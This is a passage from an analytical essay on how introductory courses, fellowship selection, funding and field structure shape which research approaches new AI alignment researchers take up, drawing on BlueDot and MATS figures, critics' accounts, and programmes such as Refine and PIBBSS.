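Interpretability stayed in the course, but its readings changed quickly. Each edition from 2022 to 2024 had five required readings on it. Two of the 2022 readings remained in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* for 2023, and only one remained in its *Unit 6* for 2024, a 2020 article about how neurons combine into circuits, *Zoom In*. By 2026, none of the five readings from 2022 was required.

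This makes it less likely that one unlucky result would discourage newcomers for years. It also resembles the quickly changing code that worked best in March's model of organisations, except that March's code changed to match the members whose beliefs were more accurate than its own, while BlueDot's organisers learn mainly from participants' ratings and comments. Participants in March 2024 rated the required readings 4.35 out of 5 on average, and the organisers removed an article about the chip maker Nvidia that was among the least popular. Beginners can judge whether a reading is clear or useful to them, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the syllabus covers the right approaches.

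The organisers have also assigned criticism of interpretability. The 2024 unit required *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, and BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* for 2026 requires *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Including objections brings the course closer to the evidence sharing that worked well in Assaad's simulation. But BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* on how AI systems "think", which is part of a shorter course, kept four of the five required readings from 2024 and dropped the critical one. A reader who accepts the criticism still needs to learn what else to work on.

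### How far the syllabus has spread

The Toronto group TAISI describes the readings for its autumn 2025 fellowship as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's. The undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List* adapts its readings from the early Cambridge syllabus, and in October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was pointing local groups to Ngo's syllabus.

Others have borrowed parts of BlueDot's curriculum. Feng's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, another group's session, began with the first three of BlueDot's five required readings from 2024, in the same order, followed by one from BlueDot's optional list. The overlap was smaller in Feng's *Robustness, Unlearning, and Control*, which shared only one of its first four readings with the required list in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*.

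The summer 2026 reading group at MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) covers much the same methods as BlueDot's course, and neither has a week on agent foundations. For the week on control and oversight, MAIA assigns an introduction that BlueDot wrote and a paper on monitoring models' reasoning that BlueDot also requires. The syllabuses probably overlap partly because MAIA copied from BlueDot and partly because both describe the same field.

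The programs people usually join after these courses reinforce the overlap. BlueDot recommends ARENA's interpretability material as optional reading. MATS told applicants for winter 2023–24 that its ideal candidate would know as much about AI safety as someone who had completed the BlueDot course.

In the same winter, MATS stopped using Alignment 201, mainly because it was designed for remote study and a wide audience. Most fellows joined a common series of seven discussions on questions such as how AGI will arise and how hard alignment is. Neel Nanda's fellows instead had a month of separate training in interpretability. The median fellow attended four of the seven discussions, and more than half wanted fewer, so MATS planned to make the discussions opt-in.

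Other courses divide the subject differently:

- The Center for AI Safety's textbook and course, AISES, starts from four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. It then treats monitoring, robustness and alignment as parts of making a single system safe.
- The AI Safety Atlas is a textbook by the French organisation CeSIA. A directory of courses, *Self study*, describes it as a systematic map of the field, covering both technical alignment and governance.
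- Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) introduces a course that focuses on measurement and scale, on the grounds that researchers can usually improve whatever they can measure.
- PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, has run an introductory course called Key Phenomena in AI Risk.

So a newcomer can find another starting point. The textbooks and the measurement course show that organisers can frame the field differently without teaching more unusual approaches. For instance, a focus on measurement probably suits evals better than agent foundations, where researchers are still trying to define what to measure.

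### From the reading list to the reader

Participants don't always read what a syllabus assigns. By BlueDot's best estimate, 44 percent of 2023 participants attended the last taught session, and the choice between governance and agent foundations came at or near the end. If half of the remaining participants were in groups that chose agent foundations, only about 22 percent of the original intake discussed it. Removing the unit therefore affected fewer participants than the syllabus suggests. Attendance at the end of the taught part rose to around 70 percent in 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro*, so the approaches that remained on the syllabus reached a larger share of participants.

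There is a little evidence about what participants believed. In one session of the March 2024 course, they voted on statements about questions such as whether transformative AI would resemble existing technology. Jones reports that the groups that tried out the activities "agreed probably too much", and the organisers changed some of the statements to get livelier discussions. The agreement could have come from the readings, the kind of people who apply, or statements that almost anyone would accept. A vote on the same statements before the first reading would have helped separate these explanations.

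A few participants say that the course changed their work. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, Tennant writes that the unit on interpretability "changed what I'm working on". Tennant was a software engineer who had already read about AI safety, and might have found interpretability without the course. People whose plans stayed the same have less reason to write about the course, so these accounts can't show how often a syllabus changes what people work on.

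## Which research areas new alignment researchers enter

BlueDot Impact offered 342 of 450 applicants a place on its 2022 alignment course. Only 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. BlueDot estimates from their online profiles and a survey that 123 of them were doing so roughly full time by 2024. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already hoped for such a career when they applied. BlueDot thinks most of the other 20 would be doing something else if they hadn't taken the course.

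BlueDot had no comparison group of similar people who never took the course, so the rise from 18 to 123 doesn't measure the course's effect. The rise also doesn't show which approaches the graduates chose. The count would be 123 if they had spread evenly over five areas, which would make the effective number of approaches 5. It would also be 123 if 115 of them worked on interpretability and two in each of four other areas, which would make the effective number 1.14.

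### MATS fellows by area

The most useful figures by area come from the MATS fellowship, which sorts its fellows' work into broad tracks. The agency track covers agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, value learning and shard theory. For winter 2024–25, MATS published the number of fellows in each track. For the next two cohorts, MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) listed fellows' end-of-programme posters by category.

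| | Winter 2023–24 (share of research) | Winter 2024–25 (fellows) | Summer 2025 (posters) | Winter 2026 (posters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 18 (23%) | 11 (15%) | 17 (31%) |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 24 (31%) | 21 (30%) | 13 (24%) |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17 (22%) | 14 (20%) | 6 (11%) |
| Agency | – | 10 (13%) | 9 (13%) | 6 (11%) |
| Governance | – | 8 (10%) | 8 (11%) | 8 (15%) |
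| Security | – | – | 8 (11%) | 4 (7%) |
| Effective number | 3.3 to 3.9 | 4.38 | 5.21 | 4.78 |
| Effective number without security | – | 4.38 | 4.40 | 4.21 |

For winter 2024–25, the squares of the five numbers add up to 1,353, so the effective number of research areas is 77² divided by 1,353, or 4.38. The first cohort's effective number is a range because the remaining 21 percent of its research has no published breakdown. It was 3.3 if all of that research was in one area, and close to 3.9 if it was spread over many.

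MATS fellows became more evenly spread across research areas after winter 2023–24. MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability in winter 2024–25 and increased the shares of evaluations and of oversight and control. It had been taking about 60 fellows into a field of about 500 technical researchers, and had warned that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might accidentally steer the whole field.

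Since then, the spread across research areas, excluding security, has hardly changed. Interpretability fell to 15 percent of posters in summer 2025 but was back at 31 percent in the next cohort, so a single cohort is weak evidence of a trend.

Some cohorts are missing from the figures. For summer 2024, MATS planned to devote 35 percent of research to interpretability, 27 percent to oversight and control, and 17 percent to evaluations, but it does not seem to have published what the fellows actually did. There also seems to be no public breakdown by area for summer or autumn 2026, the first cohorts after MATS grew to 120 fellows and then moved to three programmes a year. The figures therefore stop just before the period when MATS could influence the field most.

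### How units and categories change the result

A cohort's mix of research areas can look different depending on what one counts. In winter 2023–24, interpretability made up 44 percent of research but featured in 52 percent of the presentations. In winter 2024–25, the effective number was 4.72 for mentors and 4.38 for fellows, because some mentors took more fellows than others. Counting posters gives a team of four the same weight as one person, and in winter 2026, 87 fellows produced 54 posters.

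SPAR, the programme that matches beginners with mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026 and placed some of them in more than one research area. For example, it listed a project on detecting deceptive intentions inside a model under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Anyone calculating each area's share of the projects would have to count this one three times, split it into thirds or choose one label.

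The choice of categories matters even more. MATS had no security track in winter 2024–25, so any fellow who worked on security that season appeared under another heading. Adding a separate category raises the effective number even if nobody changes what they work on. Leaving security out removes this effect but ignores real work. Combining security with governance gives an effective number of 4.60 for summer 2025 and 4.33 for winter 2026.

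Different categories can even reverse the direction of change. MATS has since reorganised its tracks, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists a single Empirical track, which would include most work on interpretability, control and evaluations. Suppose that one merges these areas in the earlier cohorts too and leaves out security:

| | Winter 2024–25 | Winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five categories | 4.38 | 4.21 |
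| Three categories (empirical, agency, governance) | 1.63 | 1.79 |

The cohort became slightly less diverse when measured with five categories, but slightly more diverse with three. Both results are correct because interpretability made up a larger share of empirical work, while empirical work as a whole fell from 77 to 72 percent.

These differences are also small compared with the uncertainty about how to label a project. At least six posters from summer 2025 were about the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and the organisers put one under interpretability, two under evaluations, and three under oversight and control. In winter 2026, the interpretability posters included work on monitoring such reasoning. If the organisers had put three of the 17 interpretability posters under evaluations instead, the effective number without security would have been 4.58 rather than 4.21,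 and the cohort would have looked more diverse than the one from winter 2024–25.

### Changes inside a track

The agency track made up about the same share of the cohort in summer 2025 as in winter 2024–25, but this doesn't show that agent foundations kept its share, because the track also includes other kinds of work. At least four of its nine summer posters were about language models, including one on how well models negotiate with weaker ones. Another proposed mathematical foundations for a theory of agency, which is much closer to agent foundations.

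Suppose that five of the ten agency fellows in winter 2024–25 worked on agent foundations and five on cooperation between AI systems, and that all ten in the next cohort worked on cooperation. The effective number would stay at 4.38, although agent foundations had disappeared. If the two approaches were counted separately, it would still fall only from 4.55 to 4.38. A reader interested in unusual approaches would learn more from a list of project titles than from either number.

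Larger tracks have the same problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) treats pragmatic interpretability and complete reverse-engineering as separate agendas. If every interpretability fellow moved from one to the other, the interpretability track's share would not change. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) also divides evaluations into several agendas, with 34 papers on general capabilities, 13 on autonomy, 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation, and 6 on weapons of mass destruction.

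Judging whether researchers share assumptions requires categories based on those assumptions, such as whether a project depends on future AI systems resembling today's language models. Most of the posters on interpretability, control and evaluations might then belong in the same category. Making the categories finer would not be enough, because with enough of them every project becomes its own approach and every cohort looks diverse.

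### The field that fellows join

For the established workforce, the best available count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists organisations with an estimated number of staff and one category each. Adding up its entries for the 604 people at active technical organisations gives these totals:

| Category | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
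| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Security | 21 | 3% |
| Control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Eight smaller categories | 30 | 5% |

The effective number is 5.25, but it depends heavily on the largest category, which isn't defined by a research approach. That category contains 15 organisations, including Google DeepMind, several academic groups and MATS itself. If each of the 15 had its own approach, the effective number would be 9.87.

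Each organisation's staff also count towards only one category. All 40 people listed for Anthropic are counted under interpretability, although the company has separate teams for control, oversight and alignment evaluations. If ten of the 40 work on control, counting them there would nearly double that category, from 11 people to 21.

It is also unclear who should be counted. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. Most of them work on teams at AI companies that turn a raw model into a product. That is almost as many people as the whole technical workforce in the other count. Adding 500 of them as another category would lower the effective number from 5.25 to about 3.8. The field therefore looks considerably more concentrated if product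 teams' work counts as alignment research.

Despite these problems, MATS does not appear to neglect agency research relative to the rest of the field. It placed 13 percent of its winter 2024–25 fellows in its agency track. The categories closest to that track are agent foundations, multi-agent alignment and value learning, which together have 22 staff, or about 4 percent of the total, though some of the people under "miscellaneous" may do similar work.

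MATS fellows may struggle to stay in these areas, however. With two cohorts a year and nine or ten fellows per cohort, MATS would train almost as many people for this kind of research each year as the listed organisations employ. Unless those organisations grow quickly or funders pay for independent work, many of these fellows will have to change topic. A study would need to follow fellows beyond the end of the fellowship to detect this.

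The yearly reviews of research agendas are hard to use for following the field over time because their categories keep changing. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025), the 2025 edition covers about 70 agendas and has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers attribute the increase to both the field's growth and a more thorough search. They also changed the main division of the field from controlling versus understanding AI to methods that look inside a model versus methods that don't. A person or a paper can appear under several agendas.

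The reviewers keep a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive and a separate list of those with no public output that year. If they kept the same definitions for several years, these lists could still be used to track the loss of small approaches, which barely changes the effective number. The lists would not show whether researchers dropped an agenda because they had tested the idea and found it inadequate or because they had run out of money.

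Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) also sorts agendas by the problem they address. It lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist correction. Researchers could be spread across many methods and still mostly neglect a problem such as resistance to correction.

### Separate networks for safety and ethics

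In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller looked at who works with whom to study the division between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 45 percent contained only safety terms, 46 percent contained only ethics terms, and the rest contained both.

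Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same category. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the category labels at random.

They also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains between the two communities. The figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from a few authors having a great many collaborators and would exist without any division between safety and ethics. The finding is therefore limited evidence that contact between the communities depends on very few people. Half of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields, so many researchers do not belong neatly to either.

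The study doesn't measure diversity within alignment, because it counts interpretability, control and scalable oversight all as safety. It also leaves out preprints and journals, though much alignment research first appears outside conferences. It is relevant because it describes two communities with different assumptions and few links between them. Roytburg and Miller want more collaboration. In Zollman's model, however, sparse links can keep an approach from being abandoned, and in Derex and Boyd's experiment separate groups made more progress as long as they shared their findings. Merging the two communities' training could therefore reduce diversity, while occasional joint projects might let each use the other's results.

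### Who gets a fellowship

MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, 15 percent of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, when it accepted about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. BlueDot offered a place to 76 percent of applicants to its 2022 course. If selection narrows the field, it probably has a much larger effect at the fellowship stage than at the start of the course.

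Whether a selective programme narrows the field depends on how it chooses applicants, since accepting 5 percent at random would, on average, preserve their mix of interests. In winter 2023–24, MATS hired a testing company to assess the programming ability of some applicants for empirical research. Forty percent of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15 percent of applicants. Two mentors took most of the accepted fellows with lower scores, so a cohort's variety can depend on a few mentors who look for other qualities. Acceptance rates also varied by mentor, from 2.6 to 33 percent.

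More recent applicants have had to complete interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples, depending on the track and mentor. MATS (2026) invited applications for autumn 2026 from technical researchers with no machine learning experience and from people with national security and other policy backgrounds. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), an analysis with no named author, describes a score for how closely applicants to the summer 2026 programme agreed with a reference ranking of AI risks. It reports that mentors ranked 15.1 percent of the highest-scoring fifth for a place, compared with 3.8 percent of the lowest-scoring fifth.

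Selection and teaching also overlap. For summer 2025, MATS expected accepted applicants who had not taken BlueDot's alignment course to complete it before training began. This is a reasonable way to give a cohort some common knowledge, but it leaves few fellows who have never taken the course, whom researchers would need as a comparison group.

### What would separate the causes

MATS gives each mentor a number of places before it chooses the fellows, so the figures by area mainly show how many places there were, not what newcomers wanted to work on. Suppose that MATS has 18 places in interpretability and 10 in agency, and that 1,000 people apply to work on interpretability and 50 on agency. If the numbers of applicants were reversed, the cohort would still have 18 fellows in interpretability and 10 in agency.

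The winter 2024–25 figures show where a cohort can narrow even before anyone considers the fellows:

| Stage | Interpretability | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| People who applied to be mentors | 28% | 4.78 |
| Accepted mentors | 18% | 4.72 |
| Fellows | 23% | 4.38 |

The choice of mentors hardly changed the effective number. Most of the fall came from some mentors getting more fellows than others. Both effects reflect demand, meaning which work gets funded places, and would occur even if no fellow had taken a course.

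To separate the three causes, someone would have to follow the same people from before the course to their first job. MATS could start by using its application forms to publish which areas rejected applicants preferred, and to compare applicants who had taken BlueDot's course with similar applicants who had not. But people who already liked interpretability may have been more likely to take the course, so BlueDot would also need to record participants' preferences before the first session.

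None of the published records contains all of this, so we cannot use them to separate the effects of teaching from those of selection and demand. The closest thing to a test is the cut in interpretability's share at MATS, from 44 to 23 percent in a year. During that time BlueDot's course still gave interpretability its own session, and it remained the most popular area among MATS applicants. Changing the number of places could evidently shift what a cohort worked on much faster than a syllabus was likely to. But the course may have helped make interpretability so popular, and the fellows who ended up in other areas may have returned to it afterwards.

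## Reports from critics, course builders and programmes for outsiders

People who have taken the usual route into alignment, built it or objected to it can describe the motives and pressures behind newcomers' choice of research approach, which cohort figures can't show. However, only a few have written about this, most of them have a programme or a research approach to defend, and none had a comparison group.

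### Required reading as a price of entry

One critic complained that people in AI safety hardly bother to talk to outsiders who haven't absorbed the basic premises, by which the critic meant all of *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and some of the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. The critic could see why, since nobody wants to keep explaining why you can't just unplug a dangerous AI. But if everyone must do the same reading before joining the conversation, the field will be more uniform and more prone to correlated mistakes. Even people who disagree with what they read first may keep thinking in its terms.

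The critic's example was a mistake that Ben Garfinkel had found in the classic arguments for a sudden jump in AI ability. The mistake was failing to properly separate a jump to AGI from a later jump from AGI to superintelligence. The arguments were for the second jump and relied on the first as an assumption, which made a catastrophic jump look more likely than it was. The example also gives some support to shared reading, because Garfinkel had to study the arguments closely to find the mistake.

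The critic admitted that most fields work this way and seem better for it. Biologists ignore people who quote Lamarck, and people who derive physics from scratch are usually cranks. But AI safety is much younger and has fewer testable facts, so newcomers have less reason to trust earlier work.

Others denied that the field was so uniform. One researcher had started working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence* and disliked MIRI's approach. Another commenter said that many leading researchers, including Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views but accepted only parts of them.

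So people who disagreed with the founders could enter the field and become influential. But they entered before most newcomers took a course, and they may have rejected the founders' conclusions while still accepting how the founders framed the problem. The researcher who disliked MIRI's approach had also worked with Christiano and others almost from the start, and thought many of the classic arguments needed only minor fixes.

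In 2024, researchers published a study of how the AI safety community passes on its ideas. They treated the community as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed its web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research and prize competitions, and concluded that community-building and research reinforce each other. None of the things they analysed is an introductory course, so rewriting a syllabus would leave them all in place. The study describes only one community, so it can't show whether AI safety is more uniform than other young fields.

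### Money, friendship and reinvented methods

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 Transformer article based largely on interviews, attributes the narrowing mainly to money and social ties. Many safety organisations depend on a few donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers and funders often work in the same few buildings and are friends or partners. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, said it's much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

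The article concludes that research gathers in a few small clusters, but it doesn't measure this. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which, if anything, might have made it gentler on funders. One benefit of the insularity is that researchers can share results without waiting months for conference review.

Transformer also reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that many interpretability trainees ignore the mainstream academic literature and so reinvent existing methods. These trainees may all know the same alignment articles but have read too little of the neighbouring field's work. Adding some of that work to a syllabus would make newcomers' reading more alike but also give them more methods to choose from. Independent rediscovery can be a useful check on a result, as Danchev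 and colleagues' work on replication suggests, but only if someone notices that the two methods are the same.

### Easy problems and hard problems

Newcomers may also choose a popular approach because they can make visible progress on it. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth, a theorist, takes this claim as given and tries to explain it.

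In his main example, Alice and Bob have just joined the field. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its sensors may have been tampered with. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and has modest results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that he has results, but they can't easily tell whether those results will matter.

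Selection of this kind could narrow a field quickly, even if no course changed anyone's mind. Suppose 100 newcomers split equally between an easy problem and a hard one. At the end of each grant, 80 percent of those on the easy problem and 40 percent of those on the hard one have enough results to continue, and the rest leave. After three grants, about 26 people are left on the easy problem and 3 on the hard one, and the effective number of approaches has fallen from 2 to about 1.25.

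Wentworth also thinks that newcomers who see no way to start on a hard problem turn to an easier one and find a justification afterwards. He blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, whose members mostly lack the technical background to see how to start on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

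Some people who replied had felt this pressure. One had focused on producing papers for longer than seemed right, partly because short grants required visible progress. Another had spent months at a time working on the hard problems alone and without funding, and burned out each time. These reports support the argument about selection more than the argument about flinching, which Wentworth admits is speculation about what goes on in other people's heads.

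His account of recruitment fits the evidence less well. Someone from MATS replied that only about 20 percent of its fellows in the previous four or so rounds had been undergraduates. In the latest round, the largest source of applicants was personal recommendations, followed by posts on X and the Fundamentals course, while student groups came sixth. An applicant who heard about MATS from a friend may have met that friend in a student group, but groups were evidently not the main direct route.

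Other critics asked how anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. Theorists' lists of them differ, and Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. Someone who refuses to be distracted by easier work may therefore spend years on an irrelevant problem. Theorists also get less experimental feedback that could help them notice their mistakes.

One commenter compared Wentworth's position to that of language researchers who insisted for years that neural networks only matched surface patterns. In the discussion that followed, Wentworth agreed that interpretability might be on the right path, but he thought the field would need about ten times as long as it seems to have. His complaint is therefore not mainly about interpretability, the one approach that has had its own week or unit in every edition of BlueDot's course since 2022.

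Reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* still disagreed about it a year later. One argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of problems that people can solve, while another praised his description of it. They differ over how much one more person would add to each approach, which Kitcher's model takes as given.

A researcher sympathetic to agent foundations suggested another reason for its decline. MIRI had pioneered the approach, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that similar work was doomed. The researcher also thought that MIRI had been something of an echo chamber and had paid too little attention to earlier research. If so, people may have abandoned agent foundations because they all saw the same few failures, as everyone does with the uncertain method in Bala and Goyal's royal family example, and a syllabus need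 not have played any part.

A doctoral student in physics asked how to contribute without being drawn into streetlight research at MATS. One person advised the student to think about the problem from scratch and to study the existing field as an anthropologist might study aliens. Others recommended MATS as a chance to hear the arguments for many approaches, even if the student's own project turned out useless. A critic replied that such a project would use up the student's motivation and create social pressure to continue in the same direction. Whether joining MATS is good advice depends partly on how long that pressure lasts, which nobody has measured.

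### The defence of a shared framework

Jamie Bernardi, the BlueDot co-founder who had run the Cambridge reading group, thinks a field forms when people work on a problem together within broadly the same framework. Bernardi argues that a course gives newcomers such a framework. Bernardi also argues that a public syllabus helps people who disagree with it, because they can see what people in the field believe and point out mistakes or gaps.

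The removal of agent foundations from the syllabus partly supports this. Because the syllabus was public, people noticed and could object. One person considered creating a course on conceptual alignment. Another, replying to Wentworth, had already built a course on agent foundations but thought it would do better if someone like Wentworth took it over. Neither response produced a competitor of similar size. In a reply to *Why not just send people to Bluedot?*, someone from BlueDot's side wrote that the organisation had no rival as Adidas has Puma, and would welcome one.

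Bernardi also reports that people regularly told the organisers that the course had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations. That is a benefit, but it also suggests how a course can affect who gets hired. Once interviewers are used to candidates who know the standard ideas and vocabulary, someone who has an original approach but lacks that background may make a worse impression.

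Bernardi concedes that people willing to work through the original sources alone probably had a good chance of becoming successful researchers. He thinks a course saves them time and brings in others the field needs. He also admits that participants were already interested in the subject, so nobody can know what they would have done without the course.

### Refine and the search for new agendas

In 2022 Adam Shimi tried to recruit people with unusual ideas through Refine, a three-month paid programme he ran at the AI company Conjecture in London. It was for people who would develop new agendas in conceptual alignment research, which includes agent foundations. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, such people often wrongly believe they must first master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning. They also struggle to get feedback, because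 it mostly comes from other researchers, and newcomers usually don't know any.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judged that none of Refine's five participants had met the programme's original goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had moved to helping the field grow, and one needed more training. But the five published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

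Shimi thought the recruitment had been too narrow. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, a community interested in clear thinking that includes many alignment researchers. As a result, the applicants were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought the teaching had spent too much time on a few of his own ideas, and would have preferred to begin with exercises and "a sweeping tour of the state of the art". He concluded that the participants needed more common background, even though the programme was meant to produce original agendas.

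Five people are too few to show that the idea can't work. If each had a 10 percent chance of founding a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59 percent of the time, and even at 30 percent each, they would all fail 17 percent of the time. Three months is also a short time to judge by. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who appears as a contributor to Refine in the Alignment Forum's list of posts, later helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised as a rare example of researchers making headway on the hard problems.

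Conjecture planned no second round of Refine. Shimi had come to doubt its goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He preferred to work on that question himself. He thought MATS was already training conceptual researchers well, but he did not expect it to replace Refine's attempt to reach very different kinds of people. *AFFINE* describes a newer programme with a related aim, which held its first seminar in 2026. Participants tutored each other and looked for new ways to frame the fundamental difficulties of alignment.

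### PIBBSS and researchers from other sciences

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a fellowship that pairs researchers from other disciplines with alignment mentors, in the hope that research on brains, evolution or markets will help people understand AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a $239,000 grant for a summer fellowship.

PIBBSS had 20 fellows and 14 mentors in its first round, in 2022. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. The effective number of disciplines was about 5.6. All the fellows were offered a six-week reading group on AI risk before they started, so they had some reading in common, but most came to it after years of training in another field.

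The organisers, who were assessing their own programme, judged that 6 to 10 of the fellows made interesting progress on promising research and that the programme significantly influenced 12. Many of the 12 had had little or no contact with AI safety before, which makes it more plausible that they would not have entered the field on their own.

They also found that fellows with academic careers to think about tended to aim for formal papers, so other alignment researchers had to wait longer to see and criticise their ideas. Fellows who wanted to apply their knowledge to current AI systems often knew too little machine learning, and the programme couldn't teach them enough.

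*Retrospective*, by Nora and Dusan, who ran the 2023 round, describes a more experienced group of 18 fellows, typically finishing a doctorate or in postdoctoral posts. One project drew on research into predatory army ants to study groups of language models, and a law professor worked on how liability rules could reduce the risk from AI. One fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience don't always carry over to artificial networks, so a programme like this can also show which borrowed ideas fail.

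The programme struggled to attract theoretical social scientists in 2022, and most projects in 2023 were again about natural systems. The organisers said they had gained more traction in fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary theory. Someone involved in effective altruism student groups suggested that students without mathematics or machine learning may conclude they have nothing to offer, because career advice lists only existing approaches and doesn't mention that people can start new ones. If so, they won't apply, however broad the programme's criteria are.

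Researchers who come to alignment from other disciplines don't necessarily take unusual approaches. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 reports more projects on present-day machine learning than in 2023, and at least six of the twelve it lists were about language models. Matthew Clarke, for instance, came from biomedical research and worked on sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool. He found that the features they pick out inside a model don't occur independently, which challenged a basic assumption about them. An outsider can therefore correct a mistake within a popular approach without introducing a new approach. For 2025, the organisers planned a better balance between technical and theoretical work.

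PIBBSS's supporters don't necessarily want the rest of the field to copy it. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, by a leader of MATS, describes PIBBSS's work as mostly "blue sky" research and says that some of it is unlikely to pay off but could be critical if alignment turns out to be harder than expected. Overall, the donor preferred the mix of research at MATS, but still gave PIBBSS $25,000. In Kitcher's terms, the next researcher or dollar can be worth more on an approach that deserves only a small share of the total.

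The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. According to PIBBSS, it has more than 73 alumni, who have gone on to governments, AI safety labs, universities and independent research. After a summer 2026 round in London, it scheduled its first winter round for November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town, with about 20 places. The call for applications went beyond the natural sciences to political theory, linguistics, media studies and the humanities, including some of the fields the first organisers had found hardest to reach.

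## Safeguards for unusual research directions and how to test them

Refine and PIBBSS tried to add variety by recruiting people from outside the usual route. Funders, fellowships and course organisers could also protect unusual directions among people who take that route. Network models suggest ways to keep research approaches varied. Wu and O'Connor reviewed these and asked which would be practical and ethical in real science.

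### Which mechanisms are worth using

In Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulations, each scientist occasionally tried the method that looked worse. Wu and O'Connor point out that a field could instead agree that a few people will always work on such methods and tell everyone what they find. Those few people wouldn't have to believe in the methods to work on them.

Diversity can cause harm beyond slowing a field down. In medicine, testing a worse treatment can hurt patients. Companies can also exploit disagreement, as tobacco firms did when they paid for research on asbestos to raise doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

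Wu and O'Connor reject several mechanisms that help simulated groups:

- Limiting communication would waste good data, and it helps only with hard problems, which are difficult to identify in advance. They make an exception for temporary separation as a check on errors. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope, for instance, each made their own image of a black hole before comparing results.
- Stubbornness and mild confirmation bias keep scientists testing unpopular theories, but nobody can control the dose, and too much of either can split a community for good.
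- When a dominant group ignores a marginalized one, the marginalized group learns more, because it sees everyone's results. But this is unjust, and the dominant group may go on preferring the worse theory.

They favour three other measures: funders that coordinate research topics, a duty on companies to share their research, and more support for marginalized scholars.

The case for a duty to share comes from Wu's simulations, in which a small group reads everyone's results but keeps its own secret. That group reaches the truth more often because everyone else has less evidence and so explores for longer. If companies had to publish after a set period, the field would keep some of the extra exploration and still get the results, much as groups did in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment when they had contact only every third round. Wu and O'Connor admit that the duty could discourage companies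 from doing research. This risk may be greater in alignment, where a company can cut safety research without losing a product. The proposal is based on models, and nobody is known to have tried it with alignment research.

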